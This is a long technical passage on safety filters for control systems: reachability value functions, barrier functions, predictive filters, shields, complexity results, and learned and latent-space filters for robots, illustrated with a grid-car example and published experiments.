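The elimination algorithm gives each state a yes or a no. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, named after two nineteenth-century mathematicians, gives it a number that also measures how close the system will come to failure. The designer first chooses a margin function *l*, which is negative in the failure set and non-negative elsewhere. The *safety value function* V then satisfies

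V(*s*) = min( *l*(*s*), max over *a* of min over *w* of V(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) )

where *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) is the next state after action *a* and disturbance *w*. The value of a state is thus the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbance is always as harmful as possible. The maximal safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, give the version without disturbances.

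For the grid car, let *l* be the number of free cells, and count cells past the wall as negative. The best policy is to brake as hard as possible, which uses up *v*(*v* − 1)/2 cells, so

V(*d*, *v*) = *d* − *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

At (3, 2) the value is 2, since a car that brakes there will stop with two cells to spare. At (2, 3) it is −1, because the car would end up one cell beyond the wall. Without this formula, a computer can start with V = *l* and apply the equation repeatedly. On the grid car, the states whose values turn negative in each round are exactly those the elimination algorithm deletes in that round. The starting point matters because the equation also has useless solutions, such as any constant below every value of *l*, which would classify all states as unsafe.

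The safe action set follows from the values of the next states:

Safe(*s*) = { *a* : min over *w* of V(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) ≥ 0 }

From (3, 2), new speeds of 1, 2 and 3 lead to values of 2, 0 and −3, so speeds 1 and 2 are safe. If a patch of ice might carry the car one cell further on this move, the worst-case values are 1, −1 and −4, and only speed 1 is safe.

In continuous time, the equation for V becomes a partial differential equation, which engineers usually solve numerically on a grid of states. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) shows that the safe action set includes every action when the system is strictly inside the safe set, because no action can take the system out instantly. On the boundary, it includes only the actions that keep the system from crossing.

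This suggests a simple filter that leaves the controller alone while V is positive and takes over with the safest action when V reaches zero. Oh and colleagues call it a last-resort filter. It interferes as little as a filter can, but it is correct only if it can react instantly. With discrete steps, the filter has to check the value of the next state. The grid car at (3, 2) has a value of 2, so a filter that checked only the present state would let the controller choose speed 3 and lose the car. Shorter steps reduce this error without removing it. Borquez and colleagues tested the same kind of switch on a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing zone, and the rocket ended up slightly outside the zone because the switch came a moment late.

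### Control barrier functions

A last-resort filter is also unpleasant to drive with, since it does nothing until the last moment and then brakes or steers as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* starts to restrict the controller earlier. It is a function *h* of the state that is negative throughout the failure set, and the filter admits an action only if

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. In one step, *h* may lose at most a fraction γ of its value. If *h* starts at zero or more, it therefore stays there, and the system never fails. Among the admissible actions, the filter usually picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

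The grid car's value function can serve as *h*. At (3, 2), *h* = 2, so with γ = 0.5 the next state's *h* has to be at least 1.

| New speed | Next state | Next value of *h* | Passes with γ = 0.5? | Actually safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | (0, 3) | −3 | No | No |

The condition rejects speed 2 because that speed would use up the whole margin in one move. With γ = 1, the condition would only require the next value to be non-negative, and the filter would admit exactly the safe actions. With the smaller γ used here, the next value from *h* = 1 must be at least 0.5, and therefore at least 1, since *h* is a whole number. A car that starts with *h* = 1 or more can therefore never use its last free cell to park beside the wall, although parking there is safe.

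Drivers seem to find the trade-off worthwhile. Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator to compare a filter that uses a barrier condition with a last-resort filter and with no help. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the barrier filter than with the last-resort filter, and the barrier filter was at least as good at preventing failures.

The difficult part is finding an *h* for which every state with *h* ≥ 0 has an action that satisfies the condition. Distance to the wall fails this test. With *h* = *d* and γ = 1, the filter is the same as the unsound one-move check, and it lets the car reach (0, 3), where *h* is zero but every available move is a crash. The earlier sound but incomplete check, which reserves room for one more step at the present speed, corresponds to *h* = *d* − *v*(*v* + 1)/2. This is a valid barrier function because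 hard braking always keeps *h* from decreasing, but it protects a smaller set.

According to Schoellig and colleagues, a barrier function takes less computation to obtain than a full value function and generally yields an inner approximation of the largest safe set, but it is hard to construct for nonlinear systems. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) adds that ordinary barrier functions use only the present state, so they may force a late and abrupt correction. A value function avoids this problem because it accounts for the future. Borquez and colleagues prove that a smooth value function satisfies the barrier condition for any choice of γ, so a designer who has one can adjust γ while the system is running.

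### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing a large safe set in advance. The designer supplies a small *terminal set* that is easy to prove safe, such as the states in which the car is stationary. When the controller proposes an action, the filter searches for a plan that begins with this action, obeys every constraint and ends in the terminal set within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If there is such a plan, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it looks for the action closest to the proposed one that has such a plan.

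Suppose the controller at (3, 2) proposes speed 2. The plan "2, 1, 0" uses the three free cells and stops beside the wall, so a filter with a horizon of three steps accepts the proposal. With a horizon of two, the filter would reject speed 2, because the car can't stop within two steps, and accept only speed 1. No safe plan starts with speed 3, whatever the horizon. A horizon of four steps is enough to recover the grid car's full safe action set in every state, because it covers one move at speed 3 and three moves to stop. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) notes that, in general, the filter recovers the maximal safe set as the horizon goes to infinity.

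The filter executes only the first action of the plan and then searches again. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, the 2018 paper that introduced the method, has the system follow the rest of the old plan into the terminal set if the new search fails. One successful search at the start therefore keeps the system safe indefinitely, provided that the model is accurate.

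If a plan ends right beside the wall, a car that slides one cell too far on the way will crash. Designers therefore leave a margin that grows along the plan, because the possible errors add up. Even so, in *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations from the assumed model can make the filter fail. They propose a second calculation that still has an answer when no safe plan exists. It allows the constraints to be violated and steers the system back towards safety. This helps when the constraint is a temperature limit or the edge of a lane, but not when violating it means a crash.

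A variant that needs less computation simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching through all plans. Schoellig and colleagues call this *model predictive shielding*. If the simulated policy reaches a safe state after the proposed action, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. For the grid car, braking as hard as possible is the best backup policy, so the filter allows every action that the full search would allow. With a worse backup policy, the filter would reject every action after which only a better policy could reach a safe state.

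### Shields

Computer scientists studying programs and games arrived at much the same idea, and they call the filter a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for agents that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise have to experience disasters before learning to avoid them.

The safe set can be computed from a game in which the environment tries to bring about a forbidden event and the agent tries to prevent it. The states from which the agent can always win form the *winning region*, which in a finite game is the maximal safe set. A shield allows every action that is certain to keep the game in this region. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. Building and solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states, according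 to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023).

The specification may also concern sequences of events. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with a valve that has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Recording both the water level and recent valve movements gives a game with 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to two litres a second may flow in during the three seconds before the valve can be closed again.

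Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, meaning that the agent never violates the specification during training or afterwards. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. The model can be coarse. The tank's shield, for example, uses no information about the heater, and the agent has to learn the heater's energy use by itself.

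Both properties depend on the environment staying within the model. The agent is only responsible for environments that fit the model, so any other behaviour by the environment counts as a permanent win for the agent. If three litres a second ever flowed into the tank and the shield detected it, the shield would allow every action from then on. This causes no problem in the mathematics, but an engineer who builds such a shield should probably make it sound an alarm instead.

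### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to failure, however unlikely. Suppose that on an icy road, even a parked car has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding forward one cell at each step. The elimination algorithm deletes the states beside the wall, then those one cell away, and so on along the road until no states are left. A *probabilistic shield* is meant to help in such cases by keeping the chance of failure below a limit.

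The common designs do this one decision at a time. Some block an action if it raises the lowest achievable chance of failure by more than a certain factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a shield gives no overall guarantee. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model that gives a probability for each next state.) In one of its examples, the lowest achievable chance of failure is 10%, and the specification allows 20%. Each of two risky choices would raise the chance to 19% by itself. A shield that lets the risk double permits both, and an agent that takes both has a 27.1% chance of failing.

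Other shields check a fixed number of steps ahead. The version in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if the best continuation avoids failure over that period with at least a chosen probability. The agent may still reach a state where no action meets that threshold, and the shield then allows actions close to the safest one available. Risks also add up from one period to the next, as errors in a world model do.

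No design can avoid these defects in every model. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that both guarantees the limit and leaves every safe policy alone. Their proof uses a simple case in which a coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side it can exit safely or take a jump that always ends in failure, and the limit is 50%. An agent that jumps only on the left meets the limit, as does one that jumps only on the right, but an agent that would jump on both sides is certain to fail.

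Suppose the agent is on the left and tries to jump. Whether that is acceptable depends on what it would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the jump, it interferes with the first agent, which was safe. If it allows the jump, it must block jumps on the right, which interferes with the second. The designer therefore has to choose in advance which side to allow jumps on. This leaves several best shields but no largest one, because merging two of them can produce a shield that breaks the limit.

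Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the branches that did not happen. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best about those branches and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions. In the coin-toss case it permits the jump on both sides, so the agent can end up failing with certainty under a nominal limit of 50%. They also build shields step by step from records of what the agent has tried, and add a permission only after checking that the total risk stays within the limit. These shields keep the guarantee and permit considerably more, but they may need many records.

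### The terms of each guarantee

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination on a finite model | Finds every safe state, and so admits exactly the safe actions | The model includes every possible successor |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value function | The same, against the worst disturbance | Disturbances stay within the assumed range, and the numerical solution is accurate |
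| Control barrier function | Keeps the system where *h* ≥ 0 forever, but may reject safe actions | The system starts there, and some available action always satisfies the condition |
| Predictive safety filter | A plan back to safety always exists, but the filter may reject safe actions | The first search succeeds, the terminal set is control invariant, and errors stay within the margin |
| Classical shield | No violation, with the least possible interference | The environment stays within the finite model |
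| Pessimistic probabilistic shield | Keeps the total chance of failure below the limit, but may reject safe policies | The model's probabilities are correct |

If the probabilities are estimated from data, the last guarantee holds only with some probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a shield that limits the risk of each action. It proves that, with at least a chosen confidence, all the actions the shield allows meet the limit in the real system.

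The table can also be relied on only if the filter has the correct state and enough time to run. *Physical AI* lists recent state estimates, with justified bounds on their errors, among the requirements for a working filter. The filter also has to finish before the next command is due. At speed 3, a distance reading that is one step old is three cells too large, which is enough for the filter to classify a state that leads to a crash as safe.

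The methods that find the whole safe set need the most computation because they assign an answer to every state. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) proves that computing the maximal safe set exactly is coNP-hard even for linear systems, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

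## Computing safe sets in many dimensions

The number of states in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model of a car on a flat road has about five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. A model of two cars that have to avoid each other has ten, and a standard model of a small drone has 13. If an engineer divides the range of each variable into 100 intervals, six variables give 100⁶ = 10¹² cells and ten give 10²⁰. Control theorists call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

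### What a grid costs

Faster hardware shortens the computation, but the time required still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor and can recompute a safe set while a robot is moving. On a grid of 51 points per variable, it takes 9 milliseconds with three variables but 220 milliseconds with four, which is too slow for the intended control loop. A coarser grid of 31 points per variable reduces the four-variable time to 16 milliseconds. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge the exponential growth and recommend other methods above four variables.

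That last run handled about 31 million cells per second. At the same speed, grids with 100 points per variable would cost the following.

| Variables | Cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.4 gigabytes | 3 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 9 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes | 100,000 years |

The real times would be longer, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps.

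Some systems have a structure that reduces the computation, such as the ordering in the cruise-control example or independence between groups of variables. If 30 variables fall into 15 pairs that do not affect each other, a computer can solve 15 grids of 10,000 cells instead of one grid of 10⁶⁰ cells.

These figures apply to grids and don't establish how hard the problem itself is. A set in many dimensions can have a short description. For example, a box in 20 dimensions needs only 40 inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each variable, while a grid would use 10⁴⁰ cells to store it. An algorithm that worked directly with the inequalities might be much faster.

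### Why even checking a safe set is hard

In October 2026, Mario Villanueva and Boris Houska showed that such an algorithm almost certainly cannot be fast in every case. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* deals with linear systems, the simplest kind, and with *polytopes*, which are regions with flat faces, such as cubes. An engineer can describe a polytope by its inequalities, one for each face, or by its corners. The task is only to check whether a given polytope, described by its inequalities, is control invariant.

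They prove that this problem is *coNP-complete*. It is in coNP because every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof consists of a state in the candidate set and numbers showing that every permitted control takes the system outside the set. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in coNP. That would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.

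The proof starts from a problem that Freund and Orlin analysed in 1985. Does a polytope described by inequalities lie inside another polytope, Q, described by its corners v₁, …, vₘ? This is coNP-complete even if the inner polytope is a cube. Villanueva and Houska turn the question into one about control:

1. The state has two parts, *p* and *q*, each a list of *n* numbers.
2. The controller chooses weights *u*₁, …, *u*ₘ that are not negative and add up to 1. The weighted average of the corners can then be any point of Q, and no point outside it.
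3. The next state is (0, *p* − *u*₁v₁ − … − *u*ₘvₘ).
4. The candidate set contains every state in which *p* lies in the cube and *q* is zero.

To stay in the candidate set, the controller must make the second part zero again, so its weighted average must equal *p*, which is possible only if *p* lies in Q. The candidate is therefore control invariant exactly when the whole cube lies inside Q, so we could also use a fast invariance check to answer the older question.

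In two dimensions, the cube is a square with corners (±1, ±1). Suppose Q is a diamond whose corners lie 2 units from the centre along each axis. From *p* = (1, 1), the controller can put half the weight on (2, 0) and half on (0, 2), which gives (1, 1) and cancels *p*. Every other point in the square also lies in the diamond, so the candidate is control invariant. If the diamond's corners lie 1.5 units from the centre, the same weights give (0.75, 0.75) and no other weights reach (1, 1), so the system leaves the candidate set.

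Testing the square's four corners settles the two-dimensional case, but a 20-dimensional cube has more than a million corners, and each additional dimension doubles the number.

If the engineer already has a list of the candidate polytope's corners, they can easily check it by finding, for each corner, a control that keeps the system inside. Any other state in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, and the controller can apply the same weighted average of their controls. Because the system is linear, the next state is then the same average of the corners' next states, which all lie inside the polytope, so their average does too. The work grows only moderately with the length of the list, but a list with a million entries still takes a lot of work.

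This is also why computing the maximal safe set exactly is hard. A polytope is control invariant exactly when it equals its largest control invariant subset, so anyone who could compute that subset exactly could check whether the polytope is control invariant.

This kind of result concerns the worst case. The system in the proof is artificial, although Villanueva and Houska argue that small changes can make it more ordinary without removing the difficulty. A method can still be fast on the systems engineers meet in practice. It can even be fast on all linear systems if it sometimes fails to recognise a valid set, and a safety filter can tolerate such failures.

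### Inner approximations for linear systems

Fiacchini and Alamir's (2018) *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* presents a method of this kind, so its title does not contradict the later theorem. The method works for linear systems without disturbances. The engineer chooses a simple shape, such as a box, and checks whether the controller can return the system to the box in exactly N steps from every state in it, without breaking any limit on the way. If so, the states from which the controller can reach the box within N steps, together with their weighted averages, form a safe state set. From any state in this set, the system can reach the box and keep returning to it forever.

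Describing that larger set explicitly takes too much computation in many dimensions. It usually involves projecting a polytope onto fewer dimensions, and a standard tool took more than 15 minutes to go from 12 dimensions to six. Fiacchini and Alamir avoid this by searching, in effect, for one linear rule that turns the starting state into the next N controls, and for the largest box on which the rule works. This search is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

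For the beam in the previous section, the rule "push back by the current deviation" cancels the doubling at each step, and the motor is strong enough to follow it whenever the deviation is at most 1. The linear program therefore finds the whole safe set at once, whereas the elimination algorithm never finishes. In other systems, no single linear rule works for every state from which the system could return, so the method finds only a smaller box.

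On a laptop, the method handled systems with 40 variables and 20 controls in under 12 seconds, while a method that tests every corner of the box took more than 160 seconds for 15 variables. On 1,000 random systems with up to 12 variables, the box was usually within 0.01% of the largest valid size.

Fiacchini and Alamir's main test used a system with 30 variables and 15 controls. It is normally impossible to tell how much of the maximal safe set an approximation covers in 30 dimensions, so they built the system from 15 independent pairs of variables and computed the maximal set pair by pair. They then mixed the variables with a random matrix, so that every variable seemed to affect every other. Along 100 random directions, the approximation came closer to the maximal set's boundary with a horizon of ten steps than with five. However, they had aligned the starting box with the hidden pairs,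 and an engineer who did not know about the pairs might get a worse result.

A filter can use the set without writing it out. To test a state, it solves another linear program, which has 1,165 unknowns in the ten-step case. The filter is sound if the system is linear, but drones and fast cars are nonlinear.

### Neural networks in place of grids

For nonlinear systems, researchers increasingly train a neural network to estimate the safety value function V at any given state, which avoids storing a value for every grid cell. DeepReach, an influential method from 2021, trains the network without examples of correct values. It picks random states, measures how far the network's estimates are from satisfying the equation for V, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

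Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, work backwards from the end of a fixed period, where V equals the current margin to failure. They divide the period into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. To find the best action in a state, the program tries the maximum and minimum of each control in turn and keeps whichever leads to the higher estimate of V. It finds the worst disturbance the same way, but keeps whichever value leads to the lower estimate. This search is quick, and in the systems the method covers, extreme actions such as full braking are often close to the safest. A second network learns to imitate these choices.

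The value network then learns from targets based on these extreme actions and on simulated runs of the second network. Before moving to the preceding window, the program simulates more runs and corrects the estimates, with an extra penalty for states that the network classified as safe but from which the run failed. In a task where two cars have to pass each other on a narrow road, the policy trained with windows succeeded in 99.7% of runs, compared with 9.3% when a single network covered the whole period.

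Feng and colleagues' largest benchmark has 80 variables: one "publisher", which has no control of its own, and 79 "subscribers", which have one each. The network has to identify the states from which the system can reach a target region. It wrongly accepted 2.1% of the states from which this is impossible and rejected 0.005% of those from which it is possible. These error rates are known only because the system splits into simpler parts, which makes the true answer available. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that training can cope with 80 inputs, but weak evidence that it can cope with 80 variables that interact in complicated ways. An earlier neural method did about as well on it.

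Feng and colleagues had no exact solution for their 13-variable drone, which has to fly through a gate, so they compared the network's predictions with simulated runs. The network had predicted safety for 0.14% of the runs that failed, and failure for 20% of the runs that succeeded. These figures measure how well the network's predictions match the results of its own policy. A failed run does not prove that failure was unavoidable from its starting state, because a better policy might have succeeded.

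They also trained a filter for a racing car. The filter takes an image of the track as input, and the image's 128 × 128 pixels give it more than 16,000 inputs. In simulation, the filtered car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, on familiar tracks or on new ones. Without the filter, the same controller crashed in 56% of trials on the familiar tracks and 48% on the new ones. A small physical car drove ten laps with the filter and had no collisions, but without it hit something three times in the first lap.

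These results are impressive, but the situation is much simpler than the 16,000-dimensional image, because the car's motion and the shape of the nearby track determine what the image shows. Fifty trials without a collision are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of nearly 6% per trial.

### Errors that averages hide

Even where the true answer is available, an overall error rate can mislead. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several neural methods on a 40-variable version of the publisher benchmark. With the method that scored best overall, only 0.25% of the states that the network accepted led to failure. But on 72 of the 100 two-dimensional slices of the state space that the paper examined, the network's boundary had the wrong number of curves. On nine, there was no boundary because the network put the whole slice in one class.

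Such slices fill a negligible share of a 40-dimensional space, so the overall score barely changes. Tests on random states have the same weakness. If each of 40 variables normally stays in the middle half of its range, the region where they all do so makes up 0.5⁴⁰ of the space, less than a trillionth. A million random test states will almost certainly miss it. A network could therefore be wrong everywhere the system usually operates and still have an excellent score.

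Lee and colleagues' own method drew a boundary on every slice and got the number of curves wrong on only 27, but about 3% of the states it accepted led to failure. Which network is safer depends on which states the system will be in most often.

### Training a network to err on the safe side

Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. In a filter, overestimating V can admit an unsafe state, while underestimating it only makes the filter stricter than necessary. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the network to keep its estimates below the true V.

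Givens and colleagues build the network so that it can only subtract from the current margin to failure, which keeps its estimate from exceeding that margin. Training then penalises the network wherever the estimate does not satisfy the relevant inequality with a small amount ε to spare. This penalty alone is too easy to satisfy, and in one experiment a network trained this way classified every state as unsafe. They therefore add another penalty that keeps the estimate as high as the inequalities allow.

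They prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem, V_ε, satisfies

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

where τ is the time remaining. A filter based on V_ε would never accept an unsafe state, and it would lose only those safe states whose true value is at most ετ. The trained network only approximates V_ε, though, so the guarantee does not cover the filter that engineers would actually install.

Even so, the training seems to help. One test simulates an encounter between two aircraft using six variables, but researchers can work out the true answer from a three-variable version. ConDR wrongly accepted 0.06% of the unsafe states, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach, but it also wrongly rejected 0.65% of the safe states, compared with 0.32%. The spare amount ε also gives some protection against errors in the world model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other slower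 than the filter assumed, the collision rate stayed about the same until the mismatch reached roughly ε.

For larger systems, they checked 200,000 random points to see how far the network violated the inequalities. This gave them a bound on the violation that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the points in the space. If the bound held everywhere, a small shift in the filter's threshold would make the filter provably sound, but the bound may fail on the remaining 1%.

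### What ten thousand clean samples prove

Sampling can still support a precise claim about a finished filter. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 independent random states from the set that the filter classifies as safe, simulates a run from each, and sees no failure. Let *p* be the share of states in the set from which a run would fail. The chance that all 10,000 samples miss those states is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.00138 this is about one in a million:

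(1 − 0.00138)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The engineer can therefore say, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the failing share is at most about 0.14%. The number of variables does not appear in the calculation, so 10,000 clean runs give the same bound in 80 dimensions as in three. To show with the same confidence that the failing share is at most one in a million, the engineer would need almost 14 million clean runs.

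Feng and colleagues provide a certificate of this kind for their drone. The certified region fills 3.65% of the state space, close to the 3.73% that the network classifies as safe. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, at most 1% of the states in the region lead to failure.

Such a certificate bounds the share of states that could lead to failure, but does not guarantee that any particular state is safe. If a safe set contains a million equally likely states, nearly 1,400 of them could lead to failure under the 0.14% bound, and the engineer cannot tell which. A system that met 1,000 random states from the set could have a 75% chance of meeting at least one that leads to failure.

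Real systems also don't visit states at random. A racing controller brakes as late as the filter allows, so it keeps returning to the edge of the safe set, where a learned filter is most likely to be wrong. If the filter wrongly permits a shortcut, an agent that learns from rewards may find it and take it every time. Most of the states the system visits could then be among the failing 0.14%, and the certificate would still be correct. Sampling from the states the system visits in practice helps only until its behaviour changes.

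ConDR's tests with aircraft suggest how much this can matter. All the runs started from states known to be safe. With the ConDR filter, 2.1% of runs ended in a collision when the pursuer simply kept turning towards the other aircraft, and 7.8% did when it used a strategy that a neural network had learned for causing collisions. Without a filter, the same change of strategy raised the rate only from 14% to 16%. Some of the collisions with the filter may have other causes, such as the filter reacting a moment too late. But a filter that accepts fewer than one in a thousand unsafe states is clearly less reliable against a skilled opponent than you would expect from that error rate.

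Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use sampled certificates during a simulated drone race with 12 variables. Their formula for the number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*)

where ε is the acceptable failing share, 1 − β is the confidence, and *d* is the number of quantities that the designer fits to the same samples. With ε = 10%, β = 0.001 and *d* = 1, this comes to about 158 samples. A failing share of 10% is high for a safety certificate, but a smaller one would have needed more samples than they could process during the race.

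Inside a region certified in this way, the drone follows a learned policy. Near the edge, the program tries to certify a little more. It samples states in a small ball, simulates a run from each, shrinks the ball to exclude any failures, and repeats this with new samples until none fail. If the drone is outside both regions, a planner tries to steer it back. The certificate is calculated as if the last batch were the only test of a fixed ball, but repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe ball passes by luck. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. They also point out that their risk figures apply to the states they sampled, not to those the drone meets in flight. The calculation is also slow, taking 126 milliseconds on average when the drone needs a new command every 100.

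### Proving that a learned filter is sound

A proof has to cover every state, including those that sampling would miss. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) verifies a network that scores pairs of states and actions. For every pair the network accepts, the state must not be a failure, and the network must accept at least one action in the next state. If both conditions hold for all accepted pairs, an agent that starts with one can continue safely forever, for the same reason as in a control invariant set.

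A solver then searches for a pair that breaks either condition. The search is exhaustive, so if it finds nothing, the conditions hold for every state and action in the model. The search is difficult because each neuron in the network can be on or off. Li and colleagues' network has 128 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but the computation required still favours very small networks.

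When the search finds a counterexample, the program retrains the network to correct it and searches again. Repeated corrections can shrink the accepted set until nothing is left. An empty set passes both tests because it contains no pair that could fail them, but a filter based on it would reject every action. Li and colleagues used an ordinary network for comparison, and retraining left its safe set empty on two of their four tasks. On the other two, the part of the set that they could verify had size zero.

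Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the network's design. An action's effect on safety often depends on the product of the action and some feature of the state. Steering, for example, changes a fast car's position more than a slow one's. Ordinary networks represent such products poorly, so they use one branch that takes the state and another that takes both the state and the action, then multiply the results. With fewer than half as many parameters, this network kept verified safe sets of size 0.47 to 0.69 on the four tasks. In the simplest task, where they also computed the exact safe set, the verified set was sound but smaller than the exact one.

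The tasks have only three to six inputs, including the controls, so a grid could probably have handled them too. Li and colleagues leave systems with many more variables to future work.

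## Safe sets over images, text and learned representations

Almost every method so far starts from a list of state variables, such as a gap, a speed or an angle, but for many tasks nobody can write such a list. For example, a robot lifting an open bag of sweets receives camera images, and whether the sweets spill depends on where each one lies and how the bag folds. A language model shopping for its user receives the text of a web page and the conversation so far.

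An observation can also leave out part of the state. A photograph of the grid car shows how many free cells are left before the wall, but not the car's speed. Suppose it shows one free cell, and the car's program proposes to keep the current speed. This is safe at speed 0 or 1 but causes a crash at speed 2 or 3. A filter with only the photograph must give the same answer at all four speeds, so it either allows a crash or blocks a safe move. Two photographs taken one step apart would reveal the speed. Researchers hope that a neural network trained on sequences of images will learn which information to keep from earlier images.

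### A safety filter inside a learned model

Such a network compresses what the robot has observed into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter on latent states in four steps:

1. **Learn a world model.** From recordings of images and actions, they train an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns the latest image and the previous prediction into a latent state *z*. The predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action.
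2. **Label failures.** People mark the recorded images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A small network learns to recognise these failures from the latent state. Its output ℓ(*z*) is negative for a failure and serves as the margin function.
3. **Compute a value function.** A learning program tries out actions in the predictor's imagined futures, and so approximates the safety value function V described earlier, with latent states in place of real ones. It also learns a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.
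4. **Override actions.** At run time, the predictor estimates where a proposed action would lead. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

The third step lets the filter react before a failure is visible. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded sequence, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when the red blocks lay on the table.

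Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, where they could compute exactly which states were safe. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images, compared with 98.0% for one trained on the car's true position and heading. In 50 runs of the block task, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter and 36% without it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. A rival method, which estimates the risk of failure, reduced falls to 22% only with a threshold so strict that the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

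The main test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spilling. The team deliberately trained a bad policy, which grasped the bag by its closed end, so that the filter would have something to correct. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy performed equally well with and without the filter.

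The improvement is large, although fifteen runs is a small sample. It still falls far short of the guarantee that a value function gives when the model is exact. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Their filter also switches abruptly to the fallback policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) instead uses the latent value function in a barrier condition, which corrects actions more smoothly but relies on the same learned components.

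### When the representation omits what matters

The encoder may leave out the quantity that decides whether a state is safe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C, but a colour camera cannot measure temperature. With colour images alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When it also had an infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

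A third filter received only colour images, but its world model was also trained to reconstruct the infrared images. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at erratic temperatures and often too early. The filter had apparently learned from the extra training that lifting prevents overheating, but it could not time the lift accurately because the colour images contained too little information about the temperature.

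Other failures are visible when they happen but hard to foresee. In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

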